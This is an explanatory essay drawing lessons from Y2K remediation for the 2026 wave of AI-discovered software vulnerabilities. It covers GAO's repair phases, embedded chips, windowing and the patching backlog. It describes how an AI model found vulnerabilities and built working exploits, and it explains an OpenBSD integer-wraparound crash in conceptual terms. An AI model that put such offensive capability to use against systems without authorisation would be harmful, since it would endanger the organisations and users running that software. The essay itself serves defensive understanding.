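# Lessons from Y2K for hardening software before offensive AI is widely available

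## What was the Y2K problem, and why is it compared with AI-enabled hacking?

The Y2K ("year 2000") problem was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Millions of programs around the world had the fault. In the second half of the 1990s, governments and companies worked to find and repair it before the fixed deadline of 1 January 2000, and very little broke that day. Interest in Y2K revived in 2026, when AI systems began to find security flaws in software faster than people could fix them. Y2K looks like a precedent for the large repair effort that many security specialists now want to finish before the harm starts.

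### The two-digit year

Programmers dropped the first two digits of the year to save space. A record from 1968 held only "68", and the program supplied the "19". In the 1960s computer memory cost about a dollar per bit, and the IBM 1401, a popular business machine, shipped with as little as 2 kilobytes. Business data arrived on punched cards, usually with 80 columns, so shortening the year freed two columns per date for other data. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, recalled in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved and had never imagined the programs would last more than a few years.

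Memory became cheap long before 2000, but programmers kept using two-digit years. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate's Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem attributed this partly to compatibility. New software had to exchange data with old software, which took extra work if the new program used four-digit years and the old one used two. Experts had expected the old equipment to be scrapped well before 2000, but it was kept in use through repeated updates. The committee also blamed managers, who had to weigh date repairs against product development and market share and found the cost hard to justify to shareholders or taxpayers.

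The failure comes from subtracting two-digit years. To calculate the age of someone born in 1965, a program subtracts the birth year from the current year. In 1999, a two-digit program computes 99 − 65 = 34, which is correct. In 2000, it computes 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35.

The effect depends on how the programmer wrote the rest of the program. A program that cannot handle a negative age may stop. If it drops the minus sign, it reports an age of 65, and a pension system might start paying a 35-year-old. Or it may store −65 and pass it to the next program that needs an age. The same error affects loans. For a loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005, the program computes 05 − 98 = −93, and if it drops the minus sign, it charges interest for 93 years instead of seven. The Senate committee warned in particular about wrong data that nobody notices until much later, because users would then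 have to correct a backlog of errors while still searching for the cause.

Some of these failures came before 2000, because the fault affected any program that handled dates in 2000 or later. Brokerages began repairs in the 1980s because they handled bonds that matured after 2000, and by 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent over $20 million and hired 100 programmers. In 1997, credit cards with expiry dates in 2000 repeatedly crashed a grocer's ten cash registers, which led to the first Y2K lawsuit. People also worried about embedded systems, the chips and programs built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. If those used the same date logic, the fault could disrupt power and water supplies as well as offices.

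### Four decades of warning

Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, noticed the problem in 1958 while working on software for family trees, where dates often span centuries. He spent the next twenty years trying to interest programmers, IBM, the US government and the International Organization for Standardization in it, with almost no success. Peter de Jager, a computer engineer in Canada, pointed out the two-digit years to his managers on his first day as an operator at IBM in 1977. They told him that the trouble was 23 years away and that he should relax, which by his own account he did.

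In 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article in the trade paper *Computerworld*. It became the best-known early warning, though most organisations took several years to act on it. De Jager testified before the US Congress and the Canadian parliament in 1996, and the main effort ran from about then until the end of 1999. Companies and public agencies checked their systems and rewrote or replaced the faulty ones. Governments set up committees to oversee the repairs and plan for failures. Some members of the public stocked up on food, water and firearms or withdrew large sums in cash. A few experts thought the alarm had gone too far. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, sent out hundreds of press releases about research that suggested a smaller problem, and by his account the media largely ignored them.

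When the year 2000 arrived, there were few major errors. President Bill Clinton called Y2K "the first challenge of the 21st century successfully met". Critics answered that countries that had done little to prepare fared about as well, and people still dispute whether the spending was the reason so little went wrong.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A date fault triggers by itself when the calendar reaches it, whereas the flaws that worry people in 2026 are vulnerabilities, which let someone make software do what its owner did not permit. A vulnerability can sit in a program for decades without doing any harm. To use it, an attacker also needs a working method, called an exploit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats spotting a vulnerability as a separate skill from working out the exact inputs that turn it into a crash or into control of the machine.

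A flaw that came to light in 2026, after going unnoticed for 27 years, shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for tight security and runs many firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report which stretches of a transmission have arrived. As Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the code checked that the end of each reported stretch made sense but did not check the start. This never mattered in ordinary traffic. But the numbers have a fixed size, just as the two-digit year did, and they wrap around when they grow too large. An attacker who set the start about two billion places away from any sensible value could produce a number that the code treated as both too low and too high. The system then tried to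 write to a place in memory that did not exist, and the machine crashed. The missing check was part of the vulnerability, and the attacker's specially built message was the exploit.

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. It protects only the systems on which someone installs it, and publishing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, and an N-day is one that is public but not yet widely patched. People who find a zero-day usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developers privately so that a patch is ready before the flaw becomes public.

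Published flaws get a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A teaching page from the University of Bamberg compares a CVE entry to a car recall notice. Although the page doesn't mention it, the two are also alike in that neither repairs the defect it describes.

### What happened in 2026

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and some might be less careful about who used their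 models. So it gave early access to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing.

The technical post that Carlini and colleagues published the same day helps explain why the announcement caused alarm. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short instruction that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability", and it rarely needed further help. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found the crash described above and several dozen other issues.

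The change was even larger in building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and it produced a complete exploit overnight. This is offensive AI, meaning AI that can find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks with little human skill or labour. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

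On the day of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws the researchers had found were still unpatched. This was partly because they had been found only weeks earlier, and because human experts were checking the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues thought that AI would eventually favour defenders, once developers used it to remove bugs before releasing new code, but that the period before then "may be tumultuous".

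Public disclosures of software vulnerabilities increased over the following months. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of these discoveries to researchers working with AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

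That number is easy to overinterpret. The dates in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data explorer built on the CVE catalogue, are publication dates, so a busy month may reflect flaws found much earlier. Epoch AI also notes that some of the rise may come from more people looking for bugs, as well as from bugs being easier to find. And attackers never exploit most recorded flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, roughly the same share as for vulnerabilities in general.

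The count is too low in another respect, because only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Project Glasswing had produced by the time of VulnCheck's report had become published CVE entries. A steady rate of exploitation also means twice as many exploited vulnerabilities when the total doubles. Google's researchers, who count differently from VulnCheck, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. They attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly weaponizing high-risk flaws, and thought AI was probably helping attackers study patches and build exploits for N-days.

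By autumn, the patching effort had begun to resemble the Y2K work of the late 1990s. A later update from Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. They also collected at least 25 names that journalists and experts had coined for the surge, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, disliked such names. She thought a serious threat is harder to act on when its name is a joke and makes the problem sound unsolvable. In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

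### Dash's comparison

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the American technologist and writer Anil Dash made the link to Y2K explicit in his essay *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026). He argues that a model which gets better at writing code also gets better at finding flaws in it. Attacks that once took rare skill therefore become easy, and an attacker can tailor one to a single company or person. Most developers build on code copied from shared public collections, trusting that somebody else has checked it, so a flaw in a popular component affects everything that uses it. Dash compares this to the late 1990s because organisations everywhere have to update their systems at once to meet a technical demand that they had not planned for.

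He concedes straight away that, unlike with Y2K, nobody knows which systems have the equivalent of the two-digit year, and "we don't know what date the new millennium starts."

De Jager warned in 1998 that nobody could tell in advance which systems would fail, so organisations had to fix everything. But the people doing the repairs knew what a date fault looked like, while people searching for vulnerabilities have no such description to work from. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Dash advises assuming that every substantial body of code now in use is exploitable.

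The lack of a fixed date may matter more. A manager in 1997 knew how many months remained until 1 January 2000. In April 2026 Anthropic could say only that "it will not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. By October the company was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its vetting. Dash thought it was a matter of luck that a fairly careful company had developed such capabilities first, and expected most of its rivals to be more reckless. Some attackers were already using weaker models when he wrote, so there may be no single date when the threat begins.

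Dash has no doubt that technical experts around the world protected everyone from the worst of Y2K, so thoroughly that many people concluded the bug had never been real. He is not confident that the world can do the same again. He expects that millions of devices will never get an update, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared code were already sorting through worthless AI-written submissions before the security reports began to arrive.

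Whether the Y2K repairs prevented serious harm is disputed, and much of the comparison's strength depends on the answer. If they did, it matters which repairs worked and whether they would also work on flaws that have no common pattern. Otherwise, the case for a similar effort now has to rest on other grounds. The comparison also raises the questions of what would lead a company to spend heavily on repairs without a fixed deadline, how it should choose what to fix first when it cannot fix everything, and how anyone would know whether the work had stopped the feared attacks if they never happened.

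## How did organisations find and rank what had to be fixed?

An organisation had to know which systems it ran before it could repair their date faults. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that linked the Y2K coordinators of more than 170 countries, found that before Y2K most organisations had no complete inventory of their systems, including what each one depended on and who was responsible for it. Without an inventory, a manager could not tell how big the job was or where to begin.

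### The GAO guide

In September 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US federal government for Congress, published *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide that agencies and other organisations used widely. It divides the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. GAO expected trouble from the number of systems and the links between them, but did not consider the date faults themselves technically difficult.

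The awareness phase was mostly about getting senior managers to take responsibility. GAO wanted each agency to write a short account of how date faults could affect its work, and its executives to respond with a formal policy or charter. Without that backing, technical staff might not get enough money or cooperation from other departments. The agency would then appoint a programme manager, set up an executive council to settle disputes about priorities, and name a technical and a managerial contact in each main area of its work. It also had to judge whether it could run such a large project. Few parts of the federal government had risen above the lowest level on a standard scale of software management, so GAO suggested seeking help from organisations that had handled big conversions.

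GAO called Y2K "primarily a business problem" and asked agencies to start by identifying their core activities and estimating how badly a date failure would damage each one. The inventory then linked every system to one of those activities. The entry for a system that paid veterans' pensions, for example, would show its hardware, programming languages, database, operating system and telecommunications links, and every other system, inside or outside the agency, that exchanged data with it. It would also name the system's owner and record whether the agency still had the documentation and the source code (the text that programmers write and edit).

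Many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, which often limited the choices for fixing them. GAO told agencies to mark a system as non-repairable if its source code was missing. It also wanted them to look outside the computer department, at telephone switches and the equipment that ran buildings.

Agencies ranked systems mainly by how a failure would affect their work and when they expected it. These factors could conflict, because a minor system that calculated five years ahead would encounter the fault in 1995, while a vital one that used only the current date would run normally until 2000. GAO sorted systems into three tiers. An agency had to convert or replace its mission-critical systems, whose failure would stop it from doing its main job. It should do the same for systems that supported important functions, and it could leave those with marginal functions until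 later.

The agency then had to decide whether to convert each system on the list (repair the existing program), replace it, or retire it. GAO also asked for a list of systems that the agency didn't have the time and money to convert, so that leaving them unfixed would at least be a deliberate choice. For critical systems, the agency prepared contingency plans, such as doing the work by hand.

Organisations often retired or replaced systems. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that many organisations discovered duplicate systems they could merge or drop. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on Y2K, estimated in an interview for the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that in 20–25% of cases federal agencies had used Y2K to clear out inefficient old systems and buy standard modern ones.

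In the last three phases, agencies changed the systems, tested them and put them back into service. GAO expected testing alone to take more than a year and use more than half the budget, so delays in the inventory left less time for testing. It wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998. At the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 main departments and agencies had completed their assessments, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

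### Too many critical systems

The lists were slow to compile because agencies had little to start from. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that many companies and public agencies discovered while preparing that their inventories were "inaccurate or absent". The Department of Defense had not known how many mission-critical systems it had. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons from the effort, cites Koskinen's view that no federal agency had a complete inventory before Y2K. The Federal Aviation Administration still lacked a full list of its mission-critical systems in January 1998.

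Listing what had to be fixed could also take up too much of the schedule. Gene Dodaro, a senior GAO official, told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Dodaro, 1998) that the US Air Force had spent over 45% of its available time on awareness and assessment. The research firm Gartner recommended spending no more than about a quarter of the available time on them.

Identifying mission-critical systems did not narrow the work enough. By February 1998, agencies considered only about 35% of these systems ready for 2000. They still had more than 3,500 to repair and over 1,100 to replace, and Dodaro thought it unlikely they could finish in time. He wanted the government to prioritise among the mission-critical systems, putting first those whose failure could most seriously threaten health and safety, people's finances, national security or the economy.

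Some agencies worked out what to fix by tracing how their work got done. The Department of Defense followed the paths that information took during each of its main missions, which it called "thin line" analysis, and treated the systems along those paths as the critical ones. The Department of Housing and Urban Development listed the connections between its own systems and those of its partners, ranked them by risk, and tested the high-risk and external ones using future dates. Both methods could show that a seemingly minor system mattered because an important one depended on it, which ranking each system separately could easily miss.

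### The 43 high-impact programmes

The Clinton administration announced that 92% of the government's 6,123 mission-critical systems had met a deadline of 31 March 1999. But according to GCN's *OMB identifies must-run services* (1999), a staff member on the House of Representatives' Y2K task force wanted "a quantum shift from counting systems" to focusing on core services.

The distinction mattered because a public service usually depends on several systems in a row. To pay a veteran, the Department of Veterans Affairs sends data to the Treasury, which passes it to banks. If a payment runs through five systems, each with an independent 92% chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is about 66% (0.92⁵). The official count covered only federal systems, although many of the agencies' partners were states, contractors or banks.

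In a memo of 26 March 1999, Jacob Lew, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), listed 42 programmes that the public relied on and gave each one a lead agency (Lew, *Assuring the Year 2000 Readiness of High Impact Federal Programs*, 1999). They included Medicare, food stamps, air traffic control, organ transplants and the mail. The Department of Health and Human Services led ten of the 42. OMB later added a 43rd programme, the National Crime Information Center (Willemssen, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000).

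A lead agency had to identify every partner that its programme needed, bring them together and check that each had an adequate Y2K plan. It had to help any partner without one to make one. It also had to plan how to keep the whole programme running, for example by testing data exchanges between partners. Agencies reported their progress to OMB every month. But a lead agency had little power to make its partners finish. Lew offered no new money, and he did not expect agencies to pay for repairs to anyone else's systems.

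The policy also came late, since GAO had recommended government-wide priorities in April 1998, almost a year before the memo. Some lead agencies then struggled with the first step. GAO found in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which ran the only food-safety programme on the list, had not identified all the federal agencies and foreign countries involved. By 15 October 1999, eleven weeks before the deadline, tests with outside partners were complete for only 17 of the 43 programmes, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999).

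### How many embedded chips would fail?

Embedded systems were harder to list than office computers, because few organisations had thought of their pumps and lifts as computers. Koskinen put the number of embedded chips worldwide at 30 to 50 billion. He asked chip makers, equipment makers, power companies and telephone companies how many had a date problem, and none could tell him.

Analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. In the covering letter to its first report, in February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January: "The data simply does not exist." Test results in the last quarter of 1999 indicated a failure rate of 0.001%, or 10 failures per million chips rather than the 20,000 to 30,000 projected earlier.

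That error, a factor of 2,000 to 3,000, may come partly from counting different things. Tech Monitor reported a talk in which Andy Kyte, a research director at Gartner, gave separate forecasts for different kinds of embedded system.

| Kind of embedded system | Expected date problems |
|---|---|
| Simple controllers, as in washing machines and refrigerators | 1 in 100,000 |
| Programmable processors with a clock on the same board | 7% temporary, 2% persistent |
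| Programmable processors that reach a clock indirectly, for example over a network | under 0.25% |
| Large systems, as in factories, telephone networks and traffic control | at least 35% |

One in 100,000 is .001%, the same as the rate from late 1999, and 2% is the low end of the earlier projection. The Senate committee gave both figures for "embedded chips" without saying which kind, so the earlier projection may have described mainly chips with clocks, and the late 1999 rate may have described chips of all kinds.

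The overall fault rate depends heavily on the mix of chips. In a hypothetical plant with 990,000 simple controllers and 10,000 processors that have their own clocks, Kyte's rates would give about 10 faults in the controllers and about 200 persistent faults in the processors. The average would be about 0.02%, but nearly all the faults would be in 1% of the chips, so an engineer who knew only the average would not know which chips to check.

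Koskinen similarly concluded from the repairs that most chips did not use the date, but the computers that collected information from them often did. Airport runway lights, for example, were at risk because of the control system that switched them on and off, not because of the chips in the lights. Even a real fault could be minor. The International Y2K Cooperation Center noted that when equipment with embedded chips "failed", it often gave managers wrong information without stopping the service.

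Testing a few hundred randomly chosen chips of each type earlier could have cast serious doubt on the 2% figure for the types it did not fit. If 2% of a type had been faulty, a random sample of 150 would have had only about a 5% chance of containing no faulty chips. Confirming a rate as low as 0.001%, however, would take about 300,000 tests in a row without a fault.

Tests eventually cleared whole categories of equipment. Engineers checked lifts for about a year before concluding that the lifts had no problem. In mid-1999, the US chemical industry's trade association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure naming the systems at risk in chemical plants, so that plants without them could stop worrying. The NZ Herald reported that engineers at Auckland's health service worked through their 14,000 pieces of medical equipment type by type and found none that threatened patients.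 The usual fix for a faulty device was to reset its date.

Countries and companies that started late could use existing test results instead of repeating the tests. Early starters could also have avoided much of this work if the results had been available a year or two earlier. But companies were slow to share what they knew, mainly because they feared lawsuits and losing a competitive advantage, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Fisher and Cherry's *Y2K Embedded System Testing Guidelines*, federal guidance on what to test in embedded systems, is dated 27 October 1999, about nine weeks before the deadline.

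Organisations could not have replaced all the checking with a sample. John Gunn, who tested chips at a waste treatment plant near Auckland, told the NZ Herald that they came from many manufacturers, often through subcontractors, so finding one suspect chip did not help much in finding others like it. Koskinen also thought the worry about chips had the useful side effect of making people examine the control systems in their plants for the first time. Sampling earlier would probably have saved organisations a lot of work on simple devices but very little on control systems.

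Kyte had advised companies to start with a risk assessment and not to get stuck making inventories. By late November 1999, most had settled for something close to fix on failure, which means leaving a system alone until it breaks and then repairing it. ESJ's *Organizations Waiting to See About Embedded Systems* (1999) reported a survey in which nearly 94% of organisations were willing to wait and see what their embedded systems did after 31 December. Given the failure rate that tests then suggested, this was a reasonable bet for simple devices. It was riskier for control systems, and many organisations were relying on assurances from vendors.

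### Searching for a flaw nobody has described

Because date faults had a known form, a team with an inventory could search its programs for them. The US Social Security Administration ran over 300 mission-critical systems and had written more than 35 million lines of code itself. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) describes how the agency used a search tool to recheck programs it had already repaired and certified. By July 1999 the agency had checked about 92% of the 284 programs the tool could read and had found more than 1,500 date errors. It corrected them, and in December it certified all 284 programs as free of errors.

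Finding dates in code was harder than searching a document for a word. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in early 1999 that the world had an estimated 36 million programs in over 500 programming languages, and thought that finding all their dates would be difficult to automate. But the tools kept improving, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center credited them with cutting the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents.

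Nobody can write a search like that for every vulnerability. Tools can look for common kinds of mistake, but a clean result does not show that a program is safe. An inventory completed today would not narrow the search, because any item on it might contain unknown flaws.

Once a vulnerability is published, organisations can search for it, usually by the name of the software and the versions affected. A good inventory lets them find every affected copy within minutes, while attackers are reading the same announcement. In the 1990s an inventory was the start of a long project, but one used to look up published vulnerabilities has to be up to date on the day they need it.

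GAO's ranking only partly applies to defending against attacks. An organisation can still work out which failures would hurt it most, but it can't rank systems by the date when they will fail. It also has to be more careful about leaving the lowest-tier systems for later. This was fairly safe with Y2K, when the worst outcome was that the system itself stopped working, but an attacker can break into a marginal system and move from there to a more important one.

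### Software bills of materials

Most of what GAO asked agencies to record in 1997 has a modern equivalent. An organisation can list its machines by scanning its network for devices, or by installing on each machine a small program that reports what is running. It can find its internet-facing services (those anyone online can try to connect to) by scanning its own addresses from outside, much as an attacker would. It can also name an owner for each system, so that a warning reaches someone with the authority to install a patch.

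Software components are harder to list, because most programs contain code from many other developers. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, because their suppliers had built it in, sometimes as part of another component.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, in a format that other programs can read. It gives each component's name, supplier and version, and shows which components depend on which others. The developer's build tools can generate it automatically. The customer collects the SBOMs for all its software in advance and compares them with the CVE catalogue. When a new flaw in a component becomes public, the customer can search the SBOMs for products that contain the affected version.

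How well organisations can find flawed components depends on the quality of their software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in each product. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for their products, but the SBOM need cover only top-level components. Such a list could miss a component like Log4j two layers down. An SBOM can also raise false alarms, since a product may contain a flawed component but never use the faulty part. Equipment whose maker has gone out of business may never get an SBOM, a problem similar to the missing source code that Y2K teams faced.

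In the 2026 surge of AI-discovered flaws, very few of Project Glasswing's findings had reached the CVE catalogue when VulnCheck counted them. Even a customer who checked a perfect SBOM against the catalogue would also have had no warning of the rest. The SBOM could still help defenders choose which components to examine with AI before anyone reports a flaw. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think it conceivable that companies like Google will soon have teams of AI agents search all the software they rely on. For such a company, an inventory could be the starting point for a systematic search, as it was in the 1990s.

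Murphy and Stone are much less hopeful about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. Better lists would solve only part of the problem for these businesses, because a firm could identify every affected product on the day a flaw is published and still be running the vulnerable version a month later.

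## How were systems repaired, and what did the repairs break?

Once a team had found the dates in a program, it could fix them by date expansion or windowing. Date expansion lengthened every stored year to four digits. Windowing, which was cheaper, kept the two digits and added a rule that assigned each year to the 1900s or the 2000s. Both methods meant changing software that already worked, and some of the changes caused new failures.

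### Expansion and windowing

Expansion was expensive because business programs often found each item in a record by its position. Suppose a record has a birth date in characters 21 to 26 and a salary starting at character 27. Two extra digits for the year move the salary to character 29, so every program that reads the file has to change, even one that uses only the salary. The team also has to convert the stored records and make room for the longer date on screens and printed forms. GAO warned federal agencies that converting large databases would take a long time, and suggested they consider doing it at another site.

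All the programs that shared a file had to switch date formats together, which was hard when they belonged to different organisations. GAO told agencies to build "bridges", small programs that converted dates from one format to the other as data passed between systems. Once an organisation had switched, its dates were unambiguous and it never had to repair them again.

Windowing left the two-digit years in the files unchanged. Programmers instead added a few lines of code to work out the century wherever a program compared dates or calculated with them. One such rule reads 00–19 as 2000–2019 and 20–99 as 1920–1999. For a loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005, the program then reads 98 as 1998 and 05 as 2005, and correctly charges seven years of interest.

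The windowing rule stops working in 2020, because the program reads "20" as 1920. If a customer receives a bill in December 2019 and pays it in January 2020, the payment appears to have arrived almost a century before the bill. Programs that process future dates fail sooner. For a five-year loan made in 2016, the program reads the final year, "21", as 1921 and computes a term of −95 years. In January 2020, *New Scientist* reported that utility companies had apparently issued bills dated 1920, and traced such errors to windowing.

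A later cutoff would have made the repair last longer, but the program would have misread more past dates. Two digits can distinguish only 100 years, so each year added to one end of the window removes one from the other. With the cutoff at 19, the program already reads a birth year of 1915 as 2015. Moving the cutoff to 49 makes the repair last until the end of 2049, but the program then misreads every birth year before 1950. A pension system that handled people born in 1915 and projected payments to 2025 needed 111 years, so no single window could cover it.

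Organisations that chose different cutoffs could also misread each other's data. If a company with a cutoff of 49 sent "25" to mean 2025, a company with a cutoff of 19 would read it as 1925. Some programmers used a sliding window, which moved forward every year. This kept new dates correct but could change the meaning of old ones. A window that reaches 80 years back and 19 years ahead covers 1920–2019 in the year 2000 but 1941–2040 in 2021, when the program would read a 1925 birth year stored as "25" as 2025.

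Teams could also fit an unambiguous date into the old space. One method stored the years since 1900 in three digits and the day of the year in the other three, so 26 June 1997 changed from 970626 to 097177. This format works until the end of 2899, but teams still had to convert every stored date.

People who chose windowing generally expected someone to replace the old system before the window ran out, just as programmers in the 1960s had when they used two-digit years. Windowing was still a sensible choice for an organisation that had a year left and could not finish an expansion in time, as long as the organisation recorded when the repair would expire and someone acted on the record.

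### Why testing took so much of the effort

A programmer might add a windowing rule in a few minutes. Confirming that the rule worked everywhere and broke nothing else took much longer, which is why GAO expected testing to use more than half of the budget.

GAO described a four-stage testing approach from IBM. Testers first checked each program or module separately, then the modules that worked together, then the whole system, and finally the whole system with live data. They had to run the system with the clock set forward and back, and under heavy load. They also had to repeat tests of functions unrelated to dates, in case the repair had broken one of them.

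Connections between systems made repairs much harder to test. GAO expected repaired and unrepaired systems to run side by side for a while, since agencies could not finish them all at once. If a payment system exchanges data with ten others, each either repaired or not, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. No agency could test them all, and the combination in use changed every time a partner installed a repair.

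Many agencies could not stop a live system to test it. They needed a separate test facility where a mistake would not corrupt real records, with enough storage for copies of large databases. They often could not examine the code of software they had bought, because most suppliers kept it secret. GAO advised agencies to test these products and read the warranties carefully.

GAO estimated that formal testing finds about 80–90% of software errors and that users discover the rest. At that rate, if a large repair introduces 50 errors, five to ten remain when the system goes back into service. GAO therefore wanted final testing finished by autumn 1999, so that agencies would have a few months to correct the errors that turned up in daily use.

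### Failures that the work caused

On 8 February 1999, staff at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania were testing a system that monitored the rods in the reactor core. A technician meant to change the date on a separate computer that simulated the arrival of 2000, but changed it on a live operations computer that had not yet been upgraded. The plant's computers crashed. Staff took about seven hours to restore them, and monitored the plant with older manual equipment in the meantime. The test had triggered an existing date fault almost eleven months early.

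In other cases the repair itself was faulty. In late 1998, the electricity company Commonwealth Edison upgraded its computers to prevent Y2K errors, and the upgrade caused it to send the village of Oswego, Illinois, a bill for $7 million. That error was obvious, but a repair that made every bill 2% too high could have gone unnoticed for months.

In December 1999, a Y2K upgrade in Bedfordshire, England, left social services unable to search for clients over 100 years old. Windowing can cause this kind of error, because a 100-year window that includes 1999 cannot also include 1899. The Port of Santos in Brazil upgraded its computers in July 1999, but after the new year they could not read three-year customs registrations that the previous system had issued. The port estimated that the problem affected about 20,000 registrations, but staff could correct each one within minutes.

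The most serious of these failures came on the last evening of 1999. At 7 p.m. in Washington, which was midnight in Greenwich, a Y2K patch crashed computers at a ground station in Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and the station stopped processing information from five US spy satellites. Within three hours the military was diverting the satellites' signals and decoding them by hand under a contingency plan, but this produced only limited data. Normal service returned at 11:45 p.m. on 2 January, nearly 53 hours after the crash.

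Unrepaired systems failed too, and a few striking cases cannot show whether repairs did more harm than good. But the cases do support GAO's advice to use isolated test facilities and to prepare contingency plans for critical systems even after repairing them. At Fort Belvoir, the military received data from the satellites that weekend only because of the contingency plan.

### The patch backlog of 2026

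Patches for vulnerabilities can break things in the same way, and in 2026 organisations had far more of them to write, test and install than before. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (*Infosecurity Magazine*, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have acted on, and the ledger can lag behind fixes. The ledger also doesn't show how many users have installed each fix.

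Large companies were producing patches much faster. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft combines many fixes into each update, which saves customers work but changes more code at once. If something breaks, the customer may have to remove the whole update, including fixes it urgently needs.

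Installing patches took a lot of staff. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own employees in patching the vulnerabilities that Mythos found (Forlini, 2026, *‘A failure of implementation’*). Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, said he hired them because he worried that the bank could not work through all the findings quickly. He put the cost at over $200 million, but that figure also includes work to meet orders about money laundering, and he did not say how much went on each (CBINEWS, 2026, *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*). He expected the cost to fall over time.

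A backlog grows quickly once patches arrive faster than staff can test them. A company that can test and install 200 patches a month will keep up if 170 arrive a month. If that rises to 1,400, the backlog grows by 1,200 a month and reaches 3,600 after three months. The company can then hire more people, test less, or leave some systems unpatched.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, told Forlini that many teams were testing less. They did not always have time to test every update fully, because there were so many and attackers could exploit the flaws that the updates revealed. He thought the disruption was temporary, and expected the number of flaws found and patches released to peak and then decline as companies fixed the underlying problems. Whether that happens depends partly on how many flaws new code introduces, and on whether companies replace their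 least safe code or keep patching it.

### From report to installation

If an AI model finds a flaw in a free component that many commercial products contain, the first delay is checking that the flaw is real and working out how serious it is before telling the maintainers. Human experts did this for the worst of Anthropic's findings.

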